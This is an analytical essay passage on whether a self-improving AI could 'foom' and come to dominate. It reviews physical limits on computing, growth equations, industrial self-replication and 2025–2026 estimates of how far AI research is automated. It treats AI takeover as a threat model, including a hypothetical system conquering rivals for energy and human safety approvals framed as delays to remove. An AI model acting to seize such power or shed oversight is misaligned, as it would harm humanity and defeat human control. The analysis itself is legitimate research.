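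Reversible computing would make a far larger difference. A reversible computer keeps enough information at every step to run backwards, so it doesn't have to erase its intermediate results and can in principle use much less energy than Landauer's limit suggests. However, it needs extra memory or extra steps, has to run slowly to keep other losses low, and must still erase some bits to correct errors. If engineers overcame these problems, the next limit would be Lloyd's. A one-kilogram chip that makes 1,000 logical steps per calculation is about 108 doublings below that limit. Reaching it is hardly practical, because the computer would have to use its entire mass as energy for calculating without exploding. Hardware could therefore have room for anywhere from about 17 doublings to several times as many.

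AI can also improve through better algorithms, which do the same job with fewer calculations. If AI software could still become 1,000 times more efficient, that would have the same effect as about 10 more doublings of computing power. Thorstad suspects that some basic algorithms are already close to the best possible, since computer scientists have worked on them for decades. Mathematicians have proved the minimum number of steps needed for a few tasks, such as sorting a list by comparing its items, but nobody has done so for thinking in general.

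Even 17 doublings would be a large gain by human standards. Chalmers argues in *The Singularity: A Reply* that greater speed and numbers could bring AI close to superintelligence even if its algorithms could not improve much further. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. If there were 300 geniuses, the being would do the work of about 47 billion people. If one human-speed mind needs one of today's 1,000-watt chips, the being would need more than twice the power that humanity now uses. At Landauer's limit, it would need only about 270 megawatts, the output of a modest power station. This estimate ignores the difficulty of dividing one line of thought among billions of processors. Physical limits therefore leave room for AI to far surpass humans, but they make it harder for one AI to surpass others that are already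 close to the same limits.

### How progress uses up the room

A civilisation reaches technological maturity when it has nearly all physically possible capabilities. Every improvement that spreads through the civilisation brings it closer to maturity and leaves less for a later system to discover. If humans leave the picture soon, a foom afterwards could still draw on most of the possible improvements. But if they leave late, or if AI systems share several centuries of progress before anyone attempts a foom, most of the improvements will already be widely shared.

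The table uses the chip example, with 1,000 erased bits per calculation and no reversible computing.

| Further doublings before human exit | Years, at one doubling every two years | Doublings left | Largest gain still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17.4 | 174,000 times |
| 5 | 10 | 12.4 | 5,400 times |
| 10 | 20 | 7.4 | 170 times |
| 15 | 30 | 2.4 | 5.3 times |
| 17 | 34 | 0.4 | 1.3 times |

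A system that achieved every remaining improvement overnight would gain enormously in the first two rows and very little in the last. The improvements would probably take longer than that. If ideas keep getting harder to find, the last few doublings will be the slowest, which will also give rivals more time to find them.

Physical limits on self-improvement are the most direct answer to the argument from unlimited time. If the chance of a foom is 0.1 per cent a year for 1,000 years, and the civilisation then reaches maturity and stays there, the total chance of a foom through self-improvement stops rising at 63 per cent, however many millions of years follow. These limits alone do not make a foom unlikely, since one might well happen before maturity.

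The room for improvement might not shrink steadily, though. A ban on further improvement after five doublings would leave the other 12.4 available to whoever broke it first. A war or collapse could destroy advanced factories and knowledge, which would make room for improvement again. Current physics might also be wrong about where the limits are. A mature civilisation could judge that better than we can, but it could not be certain.

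### Room to improve and room to dominate

AI systems could still have room to improve, but not enough for any one of them to dominate. After 15 doublings in the example, the whole civilisation could still become about five times as efficient, which would greatly increase its output. But a system with 1 per cent of the chips and energy would need to be 99 times as efficient as the others to match their combined output, and an advantage that large would no longer be possible.

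If power is proportional to the number of useful calculations, a system with a share s of the resources must be (1 − s)/s times as efficient as everyone else to match their combined power. The next table shows the latest point in the chip example at which a private breakthrough could provide that advantage, even if rivals copied none of it.

| Share of chips and energy | Efficiency advantage needed | Doublings needed | Latest starting point, in doublings from today |
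|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 times | 10.0 | 7.4 |
| 1% | 99 times | 6.6 | 10.8 |
| 10% | 9 times | 3.2 | 14.2 |
| 40% | 1.5 times | 0.6 | 16.8 |
| 50% | none | 0 | no limit |

A system with a thousandth of the world's chips can overtake everyone only if it starts early in technological development, while one with 40 per cent could do so almost at the end. A late foom through better technology is therefore much more likely in a civilisation where a few systems already hold most of the resources.

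A system could also get ahead by using more energy, and it may be able to keep doing so after efficiency gains run out. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶, so energy use could double about 44 times before a civilisation had to look beyond the Solar System. A system that built solar collectors faster than its rivals could overwhelm them by size alone, even with ordinary technology. Its rivals would know how to build the same collectors, so it would need a head start, exclusive access to the raw materials or enough force to keep the others out.

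Once the AI systems have claimed all the energy within reach, each can get more only from another system. One could still foom without self-improvement if it conquered or bought out its neighbours and came to control more than half of the energy quickly enough. But its opponents would have equally good technology and would have had a very long time to prepare.

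## When self-improvement speeds up and when it does not

A civilisation with plenty of room to improve could still use it slowly. The pace depends on whether each gain in capability makes the next one come sooner or later. The simplest model of this is a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is AI capability or efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth exponent p is how strongly A affects further progress. If p is 0, progress continues at the same rate however good the AI becomes. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of progress, and if p is 2, doubling A quadruples it.

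When p is 1, the solution is A = A₀e^(kt), which is exponential growth with a constant doubling time. For any p, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take a year.

| Growth exponent p | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 512 years | 1,023 years |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 23 years | 75 years |
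| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 17 hours | just under 2 years |

If p is below 1, A keeps rising but each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, which is called singular growth. With p at 2, A would become infinite at the end of year two. With p at 1.1, A would still become infinite, but only after about 15 years.

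In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity this way. The equation might still describe many doublings accurately before something it leaves out becomes dominant.

### Where the exponent comes from

Many recent models of self-improvement start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology:

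dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by only 52 per cent. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. With a fixed number of researchers, p is 1 − β, so growth slows down. Jones argued that human technology had grown steadily because the number of people had grown too.

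AI changes this, because better AI also provides more research labour. Suppose AI does all the research, using a fixed stock of computing power C, and let A be the efficiency with which it turns computing power into research. Then L = CA, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This has the same form as the first equation, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β. We can also express this as a returns ratio, r = λ/β, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, a doubling of research effort more than doubles the supply of AI researchers, so the next doubling comes sooner. (Readers who turn to Ord's paper should note that he uses the letter r for the exponent, which is p here.)

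Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. Then r is 1.2 and p is 1.1, and each doubling takes 7 per cent less time than the last. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and p is 0.85, and each doubling takes 11 per cent longer. Here, a modest difference in β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, determines whether growth speeds up or slows down.

Estimates by Bloom and colleagues make the disagreement over Thorstad's argument more exact. They correspond to a β of about 0.2 for computer chips and about 3.4 for the US economy as a whole. If researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1) and AI research behaves like chip research, p would be 1.8 and each doubling would take 57 per cent as long as the last. If AI research instead behaves like research in the wider economy, p would be −1.4 and each doubling would take more than five times as long as the last.

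Because A measures efficiency, the model describes a growing supply of equally clever researchers. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and points out that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence. He thinks the model may give a lower limit on what could happen, since AI systems could also put some of their effort into becoming cleverer.

### Accelerating growth that never becomes infinite

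In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, growth that is faster than exponential always becomes infinite at some date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. He replaces kA^p with an unspecified function f(A) that is always positive. The time needed for a small gain dA is then dA/f(A), and adding up these times gives the time needed to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

Growth is singular only if this integral is finite. If f(A) = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so growth is faster than exponential. But the integral is infinite, so A is finite at every date. The logarithm of A grows exponentially. If it doubles every year and A starts at 10, A will be 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three.

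This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose slowly with A, in proportion to its logarithm. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this formula to one with p above 1, partly because it avoids infinity. Ord accepts that the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow in equations of this kind, and that growth could easily fall outside it if ideas get harder to find or researchers duplicate each other's work.

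Still, rising growth rates alone don't show that growth is singular. Ord gives the example of a measure, A, that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If this pattern continued, A would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never become infinite. But after two years it would be about three trillion times its starting level, so proving that growth is not singular offers little reassurance.

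Measurements over a limited period can't settle the question either, because the integral depends on the whole future path of f(A). Slow growth can be followed by much faster growth, or the reverse.

### How long each round takes

In the equations so far, every improvement immediately helps with the next one. But AI systems improve in rounds, because someone has to design, train and test a system before it can help to build its successor. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also builds up in rounds. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder about every tenth of a second, the time it takes to travel between them. In AI development, each round may last months or years.

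If Aₙ is the level after n rounds, then Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ). Suppose f(A) = A² and A starts at 2. If A grew continuously, it would soon reach infinity. In rounds, it goes from 2 to 6, then to 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. A is finite after each round. If every round takes at least a day, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, so A can't become infinite.

Singular growth is therefore possible only if the generation time, the length of each round, shrinks towards zero. Ord proves that two conditions are necessary and together sufficient:

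- The lengths of all the rounds, added together for ever, must come to a finite total.
- A must grow beyond every limit as the rounds continue.

If the first round of self-improvement takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds two years. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, each one is still shorter than the last, but the total grows without limit. A million of these rounds would take about 14 years.

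If rounds shorten too slowly, growth won't be singular, however large the gain in each round. In Ord's first example, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. This growth is almost unimaginably fast but never singular. In his second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This growth is singular, but A takes about a hundred years to become infinite. "Singular" describes the shape of a curve, so we can't use it to predict whether anything dramatic will happen soon.

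Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If every round takes a year, but the first brings one doubling, the second two, the third four and so on, the doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays the same. Growth is then faster than exponential, but it does not become infinite in a finite time.

### Solomonoff's example

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case of shrinking generation times. Suppose AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and they run on those computers. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, at which point speed becomes infinite.

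Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, because building and testing a new generation of computers takes at least that long. The first four doublings happen on schedule. The fifth would have taken six and a half weeks without this limit, but it takes three months, and so does every doubling after it.

| Doubling | Speed reached | Finished, with no minimum | Finished, with a three-month minimum |
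|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | Year 2 | Year 2 |
| 2nd | 4 times | Year 3 | Year 3 |
| 3rd | 8 times | Year 3.5 | Year 3.5 |
| 4th | 16 times | Year 3.75 | Year 3.75 |
| 5th | 32 times | Year 3.875 | Year 4 |
| 6th | 64 times | Year 3.94 | Year 4.25 |
| 10th | 1,024 times | Year 3.996 | Year 5.25 |

From year 3.75 onwards, the process with a minimum doubles steadily four times a year, a sixteenfold annual increase. By about year seven, it would have used up the roughly 17 doublings left in the earlier chip example.

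Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some improvements take seconds, such as rewriting the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions. Training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The fastest improvement loops improve only a small part of the system, so their gains soon run out unless the slower loops also keep advancing.

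He therefore sketches an explosion in several phases. Growth starts out exponential at the pace of human research. It accelerates as AI shortens the rounds, then becomes exponential again at a much faster pace once they can't get any shorter. Finally it levels off as it nears whatever limit applies. The acceleration in the second phase would be real, but anyone who extrapolated from it would wrongly predict infinite growth.

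An infinite value on one measure can also mean very little in practice. If A is the average time a system works on a task before it makes a mistake, A becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes at that task. Another system might still do harder tasks, or do the same task with far less computing power.

### Cheaper research and wider research

Economists who set L = CA assume that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that no number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates progress in capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks.

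In his model, efficiency grows in proportion to A^η, where A is now the general level of AI technology. The share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). A number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. With computing power and the number of human researchers fixed, he shows that growth keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

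- λη > β, so that AI research gets cheaper fast enough to offset ideas getting harder to find.
- λμ > (1 − σ)β, so that AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough.

The first condition is the earlier one, λ > β, adjusted for how strongly technology raises efficiency, and the second is new. Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.5, η is 1 and σ is 0.5. The first condition then holds, but the second requires μ to be more than about 0.42, so each doubling of A has to remove at least a quarter of the tasks that still need humans.

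Efficiency alone isn't enough because the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, then unlimited AI labour can raise research output to at most 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)) times what humans would achieve alone. With α at 90 per cent and σ at 0.5, the maximum is 100 times. If σ is 0, so that no task can substitute for another, it is 10 times, as in Amdahl's law.

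Capability alone isn't enough either, because a fixed stock of computers has to be divided among more and more tasks. If AI supplies as much labour as 1,000 researchers and works alongside 100 humans, their total labour can't exceed that of 1,100 researchers, however many kinds of task the AI learns to do.

Tadepalli found that both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations that drew on published estimates, but he says this is not the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. If an AI became better than the best humans at choosing research directions, the model would include this only as greater efficiency, but in other forecasts it could cause an explosion by itself.

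### Taking humans out of the model

The two models lead to opposite conclusions about what happens to AI research if humans disappear. In the simpler one, research labour is the sum of human and AI labour. If AI already does 99 per cent of the work, losing the humans reduces research labour by 1 per cent and, with λ at 0.6, slows progress by about 0.6 per cent. The exponent hardly changes, because AI already supplies almost all the labour.

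In the model with separate tasks, research stops completely if humans disappear while AI still can't do some necessary task, because output is zero unless every necessary task gets done. The model is probably too strict, since AI systems might do those tasks badly or find ways to avoid them. But it shows why it matters how humans leave. Research continues if humans lose their jobs because machines can do all of them, but if a war or disaster kills everyone while AI still depends on human technicians, self-improvement might stop for a long time or never resume.

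Once AI can do every task, human tasks no longer limit self-improvement. But Tadepalli warns that his model is unsuited to fully automated research, because it always leaves some tasks to humans and holds computing power fixed. We therefore can't use it to conclude that only the efficiency condition matters at that point.

Humans also slow research down by reviewing and approving it. The time saved by removing them depends on what else each round of research involves. *Double Cruxing the AI Foom debate* (agilecaveman, 2018), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, contrasts two kinds of AI research. In the first, researchers have many ideas, most of them wrong, and need a lot of computing to test them. Replacing the humans then speeds up perhaps 10 per cent of the process, so a round that took 100 days would still take 90. In the second, the ideas are mostly right but take humans a long time to work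 out. If thinking takes up 90 of the 100 days, instant thinking would shorten the round to 10 days.

agilecaveman adds that humans might do little of the work and still cause much of the delay. For example, a safety committee might need only two hours to approve a new system but meet only once a month.

In a gradual exit, machines would take over these jobs one at a time, and most of the speedup would come before the last human left. A sudden exit could produce a sudden speedup if the machines were ready to do the remaining work. In both cases, removing a fixed delay mostly raises k or lowers the minimum generation time, and it does not change λ or β. If ideas get harder to find too quickly for growth to accelerate, faster approvals won't make it accelerate for long.

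AI systems would still have to find out which changes work. agilecaveman imagines that only 1 per cent of proposed changes are improvements, and the tests accept all of these and 3 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 proposals, the system would adopt 10 good changes and about 30 bad ones. If all the changes were equally large, the system would get worse, and faster rounds would speed up the decline. Better tests would solve this but might take longer.

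Without human work and approval, the main remaining limits on the loop are experiments, factory construction and energy supply. Factories and energy also determine how much computing power is available, which the models have so far treated as fixed.

### When machines build the machines

Treating computing power as fixed makes sense for an explosion that takes a few months, but not for a civilisation of AI systems that lasts for centuries. Those systems could build more chips, robots and power stations. This cycle of machines and investment, described earlier, doesn't depend on new inventions. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that doubling every input roughly doubles output once factories can also produce their own workers.

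*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimated how fast this could happen. It used US government tables from 2017 of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and applied John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can reproduce itself. The method looks for a mix of industries in which each one produces enough for all of them to expand together. A shortage of steel, for example, would shift the mix towards steel mills.

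Binder found that if machines did all the labour, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Robots and chips are such a small part of the total that a tenfold increase in their cost would barely affect the result. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

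These figures are for an economy that is already automated. At the start, Binder expects total output to take several years to double, partly because machine tools are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, a study of present-day bottlenecks, also finds that robot production can't grow much faster than its current trend until new factories open. Production now doubles about every three years on average. The supply of precision gearboxes limits production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, although Epoch AI expects that limit to rise.

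Such shortages would delay an industrial explosion today, but they matter less if humans leave the picture only after machines have taken over industry. Binder's estimate is cautious in one way, since he assumes that technology never improves. But it depends on AI doing every job in production and on the machines' owners choosing to expand as fast as they can. 80,000 Hours cites a slower estimate, in which cheap general-purpose robots raise growth to 30 per cent a year, doubling output about every 2.6 years.

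When r is below 1, progress slows down if computing power, C, is fixed. If C instead grows at a steady percentage rate g, the growth rate of efficiency, A, settles at g × r/(1 − r). This follows from the equation dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β), because A grows at a steady rate only when the effect of more computing power exactly offsets the effect of ideas getting harder to find. With r at 0.5, efficiency doubles once for every doubling of computing power. If computing power then doubled every year, as output does in Binder's basic estimate, total AI research labour would quadruple each year. With r at 0.8, efficiency would double four times for every doubling of computing power.

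So AI research could keep advancing quickly even if software could never sustain an explosion alone. If that research also made factories faster to build, g would rise and growth would accelerate. 80,000 Hours expects this acceleration to last until it meets physical limits. The shortest time in which machines can build a complete set of solar panels, chip factories and robots would also limit how fast growth could get. Nobody knows how short that time could be. Fruit flies can copy themselves, brain included, in about a week, so self-copying machinery can in principle be very quick, although these machines would also have to make computer chips.

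### Fast growth and the gap between rivals

These equations describe the speed of self-improvement but don't include competition between systems. The curve would be the same whether A stood for one AI system or a whole civilisation, so we need further assumptions about secrecy and ownership to work out whether one system would dominate.

How the gap between two isolated systems would change depends on p. If p is below 1, the follower gradually catches up in relative terms, even if it copies nothing. If p is 1, the ratio between the two stays constant. If p is above 1, the leader pulls further ahead.

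Solomonoff's example shows how much a leader's advantage depends on the minimum generation time. Suppose two systems follow the same timetable, but one starts three months earlier. With no minimum, the leader's speed becomes infinite at year four, when the follower has reached only 16 times its original speed. With a minimum of three months, both eventually double in speed every three months, and the leader stays twice as fast as the follower. To exceed the combined speed of 100 such followers, the leader would have needed a head start of about 20 months, or longer if they could copy its improvements.

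*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) argues that an explosion driven only by software would probably concentrate power in one country or company, while one that also involved chip design and chip production would spread power across many countries and industries. A software-only loop of self-improvement can run inside one organisation's data centres, so the leader depends less on what others own.

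The industrial loop would also give a leader a smaller advantage. Binder calculates that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start gives the leader four times its rival's production. That could decide a war between two otherwise equal powers, but it would not defeat a whole civilisation of such powers. If AI systems use up most of the possible software improvements soon after humans leave, a later foom would have to rely mainly on industry, and rivals would have years to see the new factories and power stations going up.

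## What measurements of AI research in 2025 and 2026 show

Software improvements alone can drive an explosion only if the returns ratio, r, is above 1. Researchers are already trying to measure r, and they need two growth rates to do it. The first is how fast AI software becomes more efficient, which they usually measure by the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test. The second is how fast research effort grows, which they estimate by counting researchers or staff. If both rates are steady, r is the first divided by the second. For example, if efficiency doubles every year and the number of researchers doubles every two years, r is 2.

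### Estimates of the returns ratio

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, compared the two growth rates in several areas of software and put r between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden used data on computer vision (AI that interprets images). Ege Erdil and colleagues had earlier studied computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI looked at language models, computer vision and one other field. Tadepalli lists most of these results alongside his own, which uses staff growth at leading AI companies.

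| Estimate | What it measures | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency and company staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

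The ranges are not all the same kind of statistic, so they are only roughly comparable. Most central values are above 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models is entirely above 1.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work out what Ho and Whitfill's figures would mean if AI did all the research. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They average the central estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency would then take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, then after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

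A λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Jones's equation rules this out because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Other things that helped, such as computing power, were probably growing at the same time. If we lower λ to 1 and keep r the same, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months instead of 17, so the conclusion does not depend much on the high λ.

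Training time is a bigger problem. In the 17-month calculation, every doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months, and the last ones take about two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Some gains don't have to wait for a new model, because developers can keep improving a model after its main training. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much progress such methods could produce, so the minimum generation time in Ord's analysis is still unmeasured.

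They also warn that existing estimates of r may be too high, because they come from years when computing power was growing very fast, and some software improvements work well only on large models. Tadepalli cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The rest was only a 2.6-fold gain over 11 years. If efficiency grew that slowly while research staff grew at the rate Tadepalli uses, r would be about 0.1. This is an extreme case, since researchers could presumably still find some improvements that work at today's scale.

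Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the main training and count a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of weaker ones. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people who published papers in a field, which may miss contributors from neighbouring fields.

Tadepalli finds that the speed of efficiency gains matters most to whether an explosion occurs. Ranked by that speed, none of the simulations in the slowest fifth led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent in the fastest fifth. Knowing the true speed would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing everything else in his model would remove only 24 per cent.

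### Whether experiments hold research back

Full automation could greatly increase research labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. If AI systems matched expert researchers and needed no more computing power than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, but even the lower figure would far exceed the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ.

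These AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, but the supply of computers for experiments would not have grown with their numbers. How much this matters depends on how well extra thought can make up for fewer experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, a cost-minimising firm will increase its computing power per researcher by σ per cent. Labour and computing power are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is 0.5 and a laboratory spends equally on researchers and experiments, even unlimited research labour would only double its research output.

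*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how the condition for an explosion changes with σ. In the table, γ is the share of research spending that goes to computing power.

| Value of σ | Condition for an explosion with a fixed stock of computers |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β, which means r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0, which means ideas get easier to find |

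If the last condition held, even a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without any help from AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

The estimate of σ uses 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each for one company in one year. It compares changes in computing power per employee with changes in wages relative to the rental price of AI chips. Computing power became much cheaper relative to labour, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. The estimated σ was 2.58, which makes computing power and labour strong substitutes.

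They then switched to counting how many experiments near the size of the best models a company could afford, because a realistic experiment needs more computing power as those models get larger. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments. On this measure, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

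The data are too weak to choose between these answers. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing power used in research, so they relied on a news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that it was always one-third of the amount used for training. In the second calculation, this means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimates of σ, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio stayed the same from year to year.

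Much depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If researchers can learn what they need from a model one-thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. But a single such gain only postpones the bottleneck. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small tests. To measure how much experiments matter, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. They admit that this would be expensive, and propose the cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much doubling each would help.

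### How much of the research AI does

Most figures on AI's contribution to AI research come from the companies that sell the AI. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the code it approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. It also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. To get the second figure, Anthropic divided its work on models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each category. Anthropic published only the totals, so Tadepalli could not use the ratings as planned, and outsiders can't check whether the categories that AI leads are the ones that limit progress.

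Even if the 26 per cent is accurate, it implies a modest speedup. By Amdahl's law, if AI did that share of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the work as a whole would go 1.35 times as fast. AI does help with much of the rest, so the true speedup is probably larger, but the index does not measure it.

Researchers have tried to measure the speedup directly with surveys. Technical workers told METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive in early 2026. Anthropic's researchers reported roughly a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think Anthropic's figure is very likely too high, and note that in a well-known 2025 study, AI tools made software engineers less productive. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily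 mean more research.

In tests of specific skills, the best models usually beat human experts at optimisation problems, even when the humans have between 8 and 40 hours, but they often fail at complex debugging. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced staff can solve in hours or days. In a comparison by Anthropic, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than humans 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. An automated system has also produced a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference.

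These results fit a warning by Cunningham and colleagues that AI may speed up some kinds of research much more than others. An AI can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but learning whether a new model design is better takes far longer. The easily checked improvements may run out first. For example, if a program already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency, no AI can do more than double its speed. Progress could therefore accelerate and then slow, a pattern they call a "growth spurt".

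They also distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that affect the economy. A system could become extremely good at rewriting its own code without becoming much better at running factories or winning wars. Such a system would have improved itself rapidly without fooming, because it would not have become more powerful than its rivals combined.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

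Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each new model would have to help researchers before progress could keep accelerating without more people or computers. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many tests. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both been growing about threefold a year, so a doubling of effort brings about one doubling of efficiency.
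2. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. To pay for the next doubling, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which means a gain of about 15 per cent per point.

They compare this threshold with the productivity gains since February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and AI gave researchers little or no clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, the average gain has been about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. If the gain was instead twofold, the upper figure from METR's survey, the average is about 4 per cent per point.

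Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. Chan and colleagues agree, and think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. An average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If, for example, the first eight points made researchers only 1.2 times as productive and the last eight brought the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent rate would be about 15 per cent per point, which is at the threshold.

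The threshold is also uncertain, because published estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ widely. The next table changes only that estimate in the calculation.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

Cunningham and colleagues list all four estimates and use the second. With the last, a gain of 9 per cent per point would already be enough. But the threshold may also be higher than 15 per cent. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year, each doubling of effort yields less than a doubling of efficiency, unless progress has sped up to match. So the best available calculation gives a negative answer for now,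 but better data could easily reverse it.

### From today's laboratories to a world without humans

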